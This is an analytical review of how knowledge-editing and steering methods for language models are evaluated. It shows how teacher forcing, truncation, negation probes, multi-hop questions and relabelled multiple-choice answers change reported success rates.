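Truncation can lower a model's score. If the model wrote "The prize went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a cut after three tokens would leave "The prize went", which scores zero. Edited models tend to benefit from truncation because editing has trained them to begin with the target.

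### Changing one setting at a time

Yang and colleagues then separated the four changes, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 random QAEdit questions. The table combines their results, and each column from left to right changes one more setting.

| Reliability (%) | Teacher forcing, cut, match ratio | Own tokens, cut, match ratio | Own tokens, cut, judge | Own tokens, natural stop, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
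| **Bare question** | | | | |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 |
| **With instruction** | | | | |
| FT-M | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

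With bare questions, removing teacher forcing costs ROME only 1.8 points, while letting it write past the reference length costs 47.6. FT-M loses nothing until the final step, when it drops by almost 80 points. (With greedy decoding, its perfect teacher-forced score guaranteed the 100% in the second column.)

Teacher forcing matters so little here partly because the answers are short. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most targets in editing datasets are shorter than five tokens, so teacher forcing supplies few correct tokens. The bare question is also the exact prompt the editor used, so the edited model rarely starts with the wrong word.

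Teacher forcing matters more once the instruction is added. Removing teacher forcing now lowers ROME's score by 7.9 points and WISE's by 24.6, because the prompt no longer matches the one used for the edit and the model makes more mistakes that teacher forcing would mask. Truncation matters less than before, probably because the question-and-answer format encourages the model to stop after a short answer. Removing truncation lowers ROME's score by 22.7 points. Since the size of both leaks varies with the prompt, readers can't correct published scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

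Adding the instruction lowers GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with both leaks still in place, which suggests that its lookup table often fails to match the reworded question. Most of the remaining 41.2% comes from teacher forcing, which can give a score well above zero even for facts the model hasn't learned. GRACE scores 3.6% when it has to continue from its own tokens.

### Leaks, easy prompts and lenient metrics

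Only two of the four settings leak the answer. Testing with the edit prompt makes the task easy, but the prompt contains nothing about the answer. The match ratio is a lenient metric, and its use of the reference answer is not a leak, because any metric has to compare the output with something. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish settings that oversimplify the task from settings that give away the ground truth.

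For ROME, the score falls from 98.5% to 93.0% with the instruction, then to 85.1% without teacher forcing, 78.3% with the judge and 55.6% with natural stopping. The two steps that remove leaks, dropping teacher forcing and using natural stopping, account for 30.6 of the 42.9 points lost, or 71%. Their share is between 68% and 78% for FT-M, MEMIT and WISE, and 38% for GRACE.

These shares depend on the order of the changes. If the instruction comes last, removing the two leaks lowers ROME's score by 49.4 points and changing the judge lowers it by 1.3. The instruction then raises the score by 7.8 points instead of lowering it, because it helps the model to stop. The total drop is the same in both orders. It is therefore safer to say that the leaks cause most of the drop for four of the five methods than to quote an exact percentage.

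### Right answers that run on

With bare questions, the judge accepts 95.4% of ROME's answers when the evaluator truncates them and 47.8% when the model stops by itself. So on at least 47.6% of the questions, the edit had stored the target and the model first wrote an acceptable answer, but the judge rejected the full output because the model kept writing.

How much this matters depends on what the model goes on to write. Yang and colleagues found repetition, irrelevant additions and false statements, but they do not report how common each was. They instruct their judge to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, so a model that writes the right name three times scores the same as one that writes the wrong name. Many users would find the repetition annoying but the answer still usable. An output such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" is worse because the extra words are false.

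*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a language model to score complete outputs from 0 to 5. In one example that receives 0 for factuality, the edited model first gives a result based on the new fact, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. A scorer that read only the beginning of the output could have counted it as a success.

Edited models may fail to stop because the editing objective usually rewards them only for producing the target tokens and ignores what comes next. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a later paper with the same lead author, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier implementations left out the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the output. They added it to the target for every method they tested.

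Their own method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes a small, carefully chosen part of the model. In realistic tests where the model generated its answers freely, LocFT-BF scored 99.0% on ZsRE, 99.7% on CounterFact and 98.9% on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real facts from Wikipedia, after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second implementation in a widely used fine-tuning library scored between 95.1% and 99.1% on the same model. An edited model can give the new answer and stop almost every time, at least when the test uses the edit prompt's wording. On ZsRE paraphrases, LocFT-BF scored 75.8%.

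This does not prove that the end token caused the difference. LocFT-BF also goes through the whole set of edits several times in small batches, whereas older fine-tuning editors finish one edit before starting the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues do not compare the same method with and without the token.

The FT-M results in the two papers can be roughly compared because both applied 1,000 edits one after another. On Mistral-7b, FT-M scored 46.5% on ZsRE and 53.8% on CounterFact in the earlier paper, and 41.1% and 59.7% in the later one. If the earlier runs did leave the token out, adding it made little difference. On Llama-3-8B, the scores rose from 1.3% to 75.3% on ZsRE and from 8.0% to 80.0% on CounterFact, but the later paper specifies the instruction-tuned version and the earlier one does not. The token may help some models a lot, but it does not completely solve the problem.

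Damage to the model's general abilities is another possible cause. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) fine-tunes a model while blocking changes in directions that would harm its other abilities. On ZsRE, CrispEdit and ordinary fine-tuning both score 99.1% with teacher forcing. In free generation with an instruction, CrispEdit scores 80.5% and ordinary fine-tuning 46.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowers the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.3% to 45.0%, while CrispEdit lowers it only to 67.9%. When asked about the status of a bird called the Cebu flowerpecker, the ordinarily fine-tuned model correctly wrote "endangered species" and then kept repeating it.

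Failing to stop after the answer does not seem to be the whole problem, because large gaps between teacher forcing and free generation remain even when the scorer allows extra text. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* counts a generated answer as correct if the reference string appears anywhere in the output, which can be up to 16 tokens long. With this scorer, AlphaEdit, a method that tries to keep new edits from disturbing stored knowledge, falls from 91.2% with teacher forcing to 60.4% in free generation on Llama-3.1-8B with MQuAKE, a test set of facts that support multi-step questions. GLIME, the method the paper introduces, falls from 94.8% to 41.7% on Qwen2.5-7B with ZsRE.

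Some target answers therefore seem to be missing altogether, but the test is imperfect. Free generation uses a chat format that the edits did not, and the 16-token limit may cut off a wordy answer before it gives the target. Searching for a string can also accept broken outputs, as it would with one edited model's answer, "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada". When GPT-4o judged the answers for meaning, GLIME's reliability on Llama-3.1-8B with MQuAKE fell from 83.0% to 77.5%.

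### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues' main results all concern single edits, but someone maintaining a model would want to keep adding edits. After 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits, realistic reliability averages only about 9% across methods. Most of that comes from FT-M, which averages 40.5%, while the other methods average about 3%.

Leakage matters less here, because even the usual scoring gives an average of only about 38%. Later edits seem to damage the model and overwrite earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they applied the later ones.

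### How far scoring has changed

Researchers have adopted autoregressive scoring unevenly. Ikram and colleagues use the realistic procedure for their main results and put the teacher-forced scores in an appendix. The GLIME paper reports both scores side by side. But *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026) still describes teacher forcing as widely adopted, and *KLOD* (August 2026) uses the teacher-forced token accuracy in EasyEdit, a popular editing toolkit. *KLOD* reports reliability separately for targets of more than one token, where teacher forcing can raise the score.

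*HoReN* (2026) lets the edited model generate from its own tokens, but the evaluator still fixes the output length to the number of tokens in the target before computing the match ratio. In the controlled results above, ROME scores 96.7% on bare questions this way, compared with 47.8% when the model has to stop by itself and a judge reads the whole answer. A reader who sees only the words "autoregressive decoding" in a paper could easily miss that the evaluation still uses the target's length, which is the larger leak.

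There are also reasons not to use free generation for everything. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) studies whether an edited model follows a passage in its prompt or its own memory. It compares the log-probabilities of two fixed answers:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ the unedited model's answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ a competing one. The paper argues that free text would mix this preference with formatting, verbosity and refusals, all of which editing also changes.

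Computing the probability of a whole string requires feeding the model that string's earlier tokens, so this is also a form of teacher forcing. That would undermine a claim about what the model will generate, but not one about which of the two answers it prefers, because both are scored the same way. The paper explicitly avoids assuming that preference predicts generation.

The same problem occurs outside factual editing. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes attempts to give a small vision-language model new skills by editing its weights. One edit for reading Arabic handwriting improved the teacher-forced result but slightly lowered the score in generation, by 0.012. Checking edits on the edited model's own outputs partly fixed the problem.

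### Whether newer methods close the gap

Ikram and colleagues provide the widest comparison, with 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each method. Their results on ZsRE include several recent methods:

| Reliability on ZsRE (%) | Teacher forcing | Free generation, with instruction | Free generation, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 25.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 9.9 |
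| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| UltraEdit | 61.9 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.1 | 69.5 | 25.2 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 57.4 |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 98.3 | 71.1 | 72.8 |

Teacher forcing gets the methods' ranking wrong as well as their scores. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 12 points above AlphaEdit under teacher forcing, but 23 points below it under free generation with an instruction. A researcher who chose between them by teacher-forced score would pick the one that works less well in use.

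The best of the newer methods narrow the gap but do not close it. CrispEdit loses 18.6 points on ZsRE when the prompt contains an instruction and 41.7 when it does not. On WikiBigEdit, it scores 28.4% on bare questions, compared with 99.9% under teacher forcing. On MQuAKE with Llama-3.1-8B, GLIME loses 10.7 points and AlphaEdit loses 30.8, but GLIME does much worse on ZsRE.

LocFT-BF is the only method whose developers report almost no gap, but the table shows a conflicting result. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured 99.0% in free generation on ZsRE, while Ikram and colleagues measured 69.5% with an instruction, for the same model, dataset and number of edits. Both followed the realistic scoring procedure. Ikram and colleagues ran the competing methods with EasyEdit's code and settings and do not mention adding an end-of-sequence token, so the model's failure to stop generating could explain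 the difference. Running LocFT-BF with and without that token, with all else unchanged, would test this.

Liu and colleagues test how the model handles a negated version of the question, which even a confirmed score of 99% on the edit prompts would not show.

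## Asking edited models questions with a different correct answer

A model that has only learned to write the edit target whenever the subject comes up would pass even under realistic scoring. A tester can catch this by asking a question about the subject for which the target is the wrong answer, or one that takes a further step to answer.

Liu and colleagues test an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English by giving the edited model the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model has learned the new fact, "French" is a good ending and "English" is a wrong one.

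### Negating the edit, the prompt or both

Liu and colleagues also negated the edit, so that the editor received "is not English" instead of "is English". Negating the edit, the prompt, both or neither gives four conditions. "English" is an acceptable answer when both or neither contain "not", and a wrong answer when only one does.

They tested nine recent locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The datasets were ZsRE, MQuAKE and two sets of false facts, Multi-CounterFact (MCF) and Wiki-CounterFact (WCF). The table averages scores over the nine methods (eight for Qwen on MQuAKE, where the paper lists no result for AlphaEdit).

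| Answers that exactly match the edit target (%) | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MCF | 97.5 | 71.9 | 97.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.2 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 92.4 | 59.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama, WCF | 73.2 | 6.2 | 69.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen, MCF | 86.7 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
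| Qwen, ZsRE | 87.6 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 64.1 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen, WCF | 44.4 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

On three of the datasets, adding "not" to the prompt makes surprisingly little difference. Results are also similar across methods, with 66.9% to 76.7% of negated prompts still producing the target for Llama on MCF.

WCF is an exception, with Llama repeating the target on only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Liu and colleagues write that all methods collapse on all four datasets and that wrong repetitions are usually more common on WCF than elsewhere, but their tables show the opposite for WCF. Fewer edits succeeded on WCF, so the successful ones may also be weaker and easier for "not" to override. Even on WCF, editing in "is not English" often makes the model answer "English" to the plain prompt.

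### How an edit could tie a subject to a string

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the editing loss, which contains no examples of when to avoid "English". They compare editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where adding a little meaningless noise to an image changes its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Editing methods also optimize for a small change that produces a chosen output, so they may find a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the words in between.

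The structure of the models makes such a shortcut easy. Like ROME, these methods act at the subject's last token, where the hidden state cannot depend on later words. If $k$ is the key that the edited layer receives at "Darrieux", then

$$k(\text{"… Darrieux is"}) = k(\text{"… Darrieux is not"})$$

The edited weights therefore return the same new value in both prompts, and "not" can only affect how later tokens use it. When the edit itself is negated, the optimiser searches for a value that produces "English" after "is not". If the model uses that value in much the same way after "is", it will answer "English" there too, as the last column of the table shows.

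But the same holds for facts the model learned in ordinary training, because its state at "Darrieux" before the edit is also identical in the two prompts. The argument explains how an edit could ignore negation, but it doesn't show that edited facts are more prone to this than other facts.

### Unedited models repeat themselves too

The strongest reply to Liu and colleagues is that unedited language models also handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight unedited models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

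Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model above, repeated its answer on 57% of questions from one factual dataset and 87% from another. The edited Llama's rates were 72% on MCF, 87% on ZsRE and 59% on MQuAKE. The two studies differ in model version, wording and scoring, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent editing failure could be an ordinary failure to process "not".

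Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing directly raises the target's probability, so models may repeat edited facts under negation for that reason alone. In Gemma 3-12B, negation works partly by reducing attention to words such as "Spain". In one attention head, the share of attention on those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the answer. An edit that writes an unusually strong signal at the subject might still produce the target after the same reduction in attention.

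Two comparisons would help show whether the edit or the model's handling of negation causes these errors, but Liu and colleagues report neither for their negated prompts. The first is to run the same prompts on the unedited model and count how often it writes "French" after "is not", and how often it writes "English", which is a true ending under the original fact. The second is to state the new fact in the unedited model's prompt and then ask the negated question. If the unedited model then repeats "English" about as often as the edited one does, its handling of negation is the more likely cause, whereas a much lower rate would point to the edit.

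Researchers could also edit a model that handles negation well. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B, it changed its answer on 97% of negated questions from one dataset, up from 58%. If an edited version of such a model still gave the same answer with and without "not", the reply would be much weaker.

### Finding the link without negation

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by asking questions that contain no "not". For example, after editing a model to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, they ask it when Microsoft was founded, so no person's name can be correct. They measure the average probability of the edit target on three kinds of question, before and after editing GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

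| Probability of the edit target (%) | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |

This is better evidence for a subject-to-string link than the negation test, because the unedited model almost never favours the target. The target's probability rises sharply when the question names the edited subject and barely changes when it names another company. On the university questions, ROME also raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the edit carried some usable information. GPT-J is an old model, though, and a similar test on current models would be useful.

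Zhang and colleagues weakened the link with an addition called Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the edited model to behave like the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. LTI cut MEMIT's figure from 33.45% to 19.96%. It helped much less in the tests by Liu and colleagues, whose nine methods included MEMIT with LTI. On MCF with Llama, MEMIT with LTI repeated the target on 66.9% of negated prompts, against 69.4% for plain MEMIT. This fits the idea that negated prompts partly measure something other than the link.

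The problem can persist with a different training method. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants facts by fine-tuning on varied synthetic documents, and reports that without extra precautions the model mentioned the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions.

### The same fact as a true-or-false question

Liu and colleagues' second test puts the target in the question instead of the answer. They show the model the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and tell it to reply with one word, true or false. Averaged over the nine methods, edited Llama answers "true" in 63% of scored cases on MCF, 65% on ZsRE, 61% on WCF and 30% on MQuAKE. For edited Qwen, the figures are 32%, 50%, 15% and 22%, in the same order. Most of these figures are far below those for direct recall, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence of shortcuts.

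The scoring rule excludes cases where the model gave no true-or-false answer before the edit, and cases where it said "true" both before and after. An unedited model would score zero, because every "true" it gave would be excluded. So 63% is a substantial effect on an answer that the editor never optimised, and it is hard to explain if the edit only makes the model write "English".

But the correct answer in this test is always "true", so a model that had become more agreeable would also do well. This may explain why EMMET scores 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen, although its direct recall is only 38.2% and every other method scores below 17%. A fairer test would include false statements, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is German. Even then, a loose association between "Darrieux" and "English" might be enough to produce "true", so a pass would not prove that the model had understood the sentence.

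### What follows from the new fact

Asking about an edit's consequences also changes the correct answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of question. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three subsets, where the paper reports that average.

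| Question | Correct answer | Is it the edit target? | ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | No | 26.5 |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | No | 37.9 |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | Yes | 37.7 |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | Yes | at least 86.8 |
| Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | No | not given |
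| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | No | 37.6 |

Direct recall is 100% because Cohen and colleagues score only edits that the model can repeat. They also keep only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit, so missing background knowledge can't explain the low scores.

Two kinds of question cannot reveal leakage because the edit target is still the right answer. Accuracy is high when the question uses another name for Prince and much lower when it describes him as the founder of a record label. A link from the subject to the target string would produce this pattern, since the second question never names Prince, but so would ordinary difficulty in combining two facts.

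The errors also don't show whether the edit target leaked. In a sample of 200 failures by ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and wrote something wrong or unrelated in 34.5%. The paper does not count how many of the wrong answers were the edit target.

Recent papers still use RippleEdits. *ChainEdit* (2025) focuses on questions like the first in the table, which it calls the most challenging category. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark to newer models, including LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, and warns against comparing methods by these scores. Depending on the condition, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the recall check, so each average covers a different set of facts.

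### Storing a fact and reasoning from it

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask questions that require a chain of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?". They test each fact separately as well as the whole question. They score the unedited model against the original answers.

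| GPT-J, correct (%) | Edited facts, asked directly | All facts in the chain | Multi-step question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

In the first row, the control, unedited GPT-J recalls every fact in these chains but answers only 40.5% of the multi-step questions, so most of its failures are failures to combine facts. If GPT-J combined edited facts equally well, ROME would score about $0.846 \times 40.5 \approx 34\%$, but ROME scores 7.4%. Weak reasoning therefore accounts for much of the gap between direct recall and multi-step accuracy, and something about the edit accounts for roughly another 27 points.

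An edited model may fail a multi-hop question for reasons other than leakage. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, point out that a model tends to look up the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones. An edit in the wrong layer may store a fact where the model can retrieve it when asked directly, but not at the step where a multi-hop question requires it.

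Their remedy, writing the same fact into several layers of GPT-J, raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the results differ depending on whether the edit target is the correct answer. For example, if the question is which country the world's tallest building is in, an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building changes the answer to France, which the editor never received, while an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain makes the target itself the answer.

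| Two-step questions correct (%) | Answer differs from the target | Answer is the target |
|---|---|---|
| ROME in one layer | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| ROME in six layers | 23.3 | 39.8 |

All of the gain comes from questions where repeating the target is correct. He and colleagues attribute it to better generalization and more available reasoning paths, which may be partly right. But in the cases where the target was the answer, accuracy on the unedited first step (which building is the tallest) fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. A model that writes "Spain" too often would produce the same results. Counting how often the edited model writes "Spain" when that answer is wrong would distinguish the two explanations.

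MQuAKE scores from different papers are hard to compare. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 reference answers in the usual subset become wrong when all the edits are available at once, because one question's edit changes the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports 26.3% for ROME on GPT-J, far above the 7.4% that Zhong and colleagues measured, and 36.5% for its own method on the same model. Scoring the intermediate steps is more useful, because a model that gets every step right is less likely to have reached the final answer through a loose association. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) does this on a filtered version of MQuAKE.

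### Recovering the old answer

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, test whether a user can still recover the fact that an edit was supposed to replace. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. The model gave the new school when asked directly. But a user could still get to Hogwarts by asking which house Harry belongs to (Gryffindor) and then which school Gryffindor is part of. Of 100 such chains of questions, 80 led to the old school at least some of the time.

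Their measure, indirect fact recovery, compares each chain before and after the edit. If $R_i$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives the original answer at each of the $n_i$ steps, and $R'_i$ is the same product after editing, then

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i (R'_i / R_i)/\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

taken over chains that worked before the edit. A value of 1 means that the chains work as well as they did originally, and shorter chains count for more. Over the full benchmark of 1,406 chains, AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B has a direct success rate of 0.958 and a recovery score of 0.509. ROME's recovery score is only 0.134, but it also keeps less of the surrounding knowledge (0.685 against 0.890), so some chains probably broke because the edit damaged the facts along the way.

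This test provides little evidence about target leakage, because its score doesn't depend on the new answer. The model may have stored "Ilvermorny" and still kept the fact that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. High recovery shows that the edit left the model's knowledge inconsistent, which matters a great deal for removing private information but much less for checking whether a reported success came from a supplied answer.

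## Relabelling the answers while the steering vector stays fixed

In a multiple-choice test of steering, the answer the vector should promote has both a meaning and a letter. A tester can separate the two by reassigning the letters while keeping the questions and the vector the same. Gao and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families.

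### How a vector can learn "choose C"

Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each prompt describes a scenario, lists A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and ends with "Answer:". Gao and colleagues paired scenarios that differ only in a detail of the context, such as the cook's role. To build a vector from taboo to expected, they took the difference between each pair's activations at the end of the prompt and averaged these differences over up to 2,048 pairs. They built vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected in the same way.

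The model's next token should be a letter, so the difference between the chef and the engineer can contain "C instead of A" as well as "expected instead of taboo". Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove the letter difference, because "expected" is C in every pair (the case $q = 1$ in the earlier algebra).

Gao and colleagues then tested each vector on new scenarios under all six ways of assigning three labels to three letters. They always steered at the same strength, about three-quarters of the way through the model.

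### Scoring the meaning and the old letter

Let $\Delta s(o)$ be the change that steering causes in the log-likelihood of answering with letter $o$. Let $y^+$ be the label that the vector should promote and $y^-$ the one it should suppress. If $\pi_0$ gives each label's letter during construction and $\pi$ gives its letter in the test, the two effects are

$$\Delta m_{\text{meaning}} = \Delta s(\pi(y^+)) - \Delta s(\pi(y^-))$$

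$$\Delta m_{\text{letter}} = \Delta s(\pi_0(y^+)) - \Delta s(\pi_0(y^-))$$

When the labels move to new letters, the first follows the labels, while the second stays with the old letters. The two are identical under the original assignment, so a test that keeps that assignment cannot distinguish them.

Suppose the vector from taboo to expected is built with A meaning taboo and C meaning expected. In the test, A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. The meaning effect compares A with B, the test labels for expected and taboo. The letter effect compares C with A, the letters that had those meanings when the vector was built. The table shows how two hypothetical vectors would behave.

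| Invented changes in log-likelihood | A (expected) | B (taboo) | C (normal) | Meaning effect (A − B) | Letter effect (C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector that follows the meaning | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Vector that follows the old letters | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 4 |

The second vector makes the model less likely to answer "expected", although its developer built it to do the opposite.

### Results on NormBank

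The real vectors were closer to the second kind. The table shows averages over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Normal / taboo / expected (two labels swapped) | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal (two labels swapped) | 4.13 | 2.18 |
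| Expected / normal / taboo (two labels swapped) | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal (all three moved) | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo (all three moved) | 3.07 | −0.97 |

An effect of 4.63 means steering multiplied the odds of the promoted letter over the suppressed one by about 100. After relabelling, the letter effect is still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18.

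"Taboo" kept the letter A under the assignment that gave 2.18, so a vector that merely suppresses A would also appear to suppress taboo. The 2.18 therefore does not show that the vectors followed the meaning well. Averaging over the three swaps removes this problem. For the vector from taboo to normal, the meaning effect compares C with A in one swap, A with B in another and B with C in the third. If the vector only shifted each letter by a fixed amount, these three differences would add up to zero. The same holds for the other two vectors.

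The average meaning effect over the swaps is 0.92, and the average letter effect is 3.63. If the two effects add, they should produce a gain of 4.55 under the original labels, which is close to the measured 4.63. By this estimate, about four-fifths of the original gain came from the letters and one-fifth from the meaning.

### Separating the letter from the row

These tests always put A in the first row of the list and C in the third, so they could not distinguish "choose C" from "choose the last option". Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six label assignments with six row orders and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which makes 108 conditions for each vector and test pair. They treat the identifiers as corresponding by position in each set: A with X and 1, B with Y and 2, and C with Z and 3.

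In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the options appear in the order Z, X, Y. For the vector from taboo to expected, the meaning effect is the change in X minus the change in Y. The identifier effect is the change in Z minus the change in X, because Z corresponds to C and X to A. The row effect is the change in Y minus the change in Z, because Y is in the third row and Z in the first.

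| Average effect over the 108 conditions | Meaning | Identifier | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

These averages exclude combinations of model, labels and identifiers where the unsteered model failed a simple comprehension test on the answer key. The identifier matters more than the row in every model, but in Qwen the meaning matters more than either.

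Much of the identifier effect is specific to the letters A, B and C. In Mistral, the effect falls from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. Gao and colleagues therefore do not suggest that the models represent an abstract idea of "the third identifier".

The new labels may have confused the models, which before steering classified only 47% to 51% of scenarios correctly on average, against 33% by chance. But confusion alone doesn't seem to explain why the identifier effect is larger than the meaning effect, because it is also larger, by 0.43 on average, on the 309 pairs of scenarios that a model had classified correctly under all six letter assignments.

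### The layer and the part of the vector that matter

Researchers usually apply CAA earlier than three-quarters of the way through the model. Panickssery and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 2 model at layer 13 of 32. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used separate validation questions to choose the best layer for each of seven behaviours. These layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

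Depth strongly affects what the vector controls. Gao and colleagues repeated the relabelling test at four depths, using vectors of equal length, and measured how the options' probabilities changed.

| Depth in the model | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the model, the meaning effect is about twice the letter effect. The NormBank results are therefore a strong reason for caution about late layers, but a weaker one about the middle layers, where CAA often works best.

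Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the late-layer vector that changes the letter. For each training prompt, they computed the direction in which a small push to the hidden state most quickly changes the model's preference between two letters. These directions lie mostly in a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, out of about 4,000. They then split the steering vector into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it:

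$$v = v_\parallel + v_\perp, \qquad \frac{\|v_\parallel\|^2}{\|v\|^2} = 0.154$$

The inside part has 15.4% of the squared norm, so its length is about 39% of the full vector's. Used alone, it retains 96.3% of the letter effect. The outside part has 84.6% of the squared norm and retains 1.0% of the effect.

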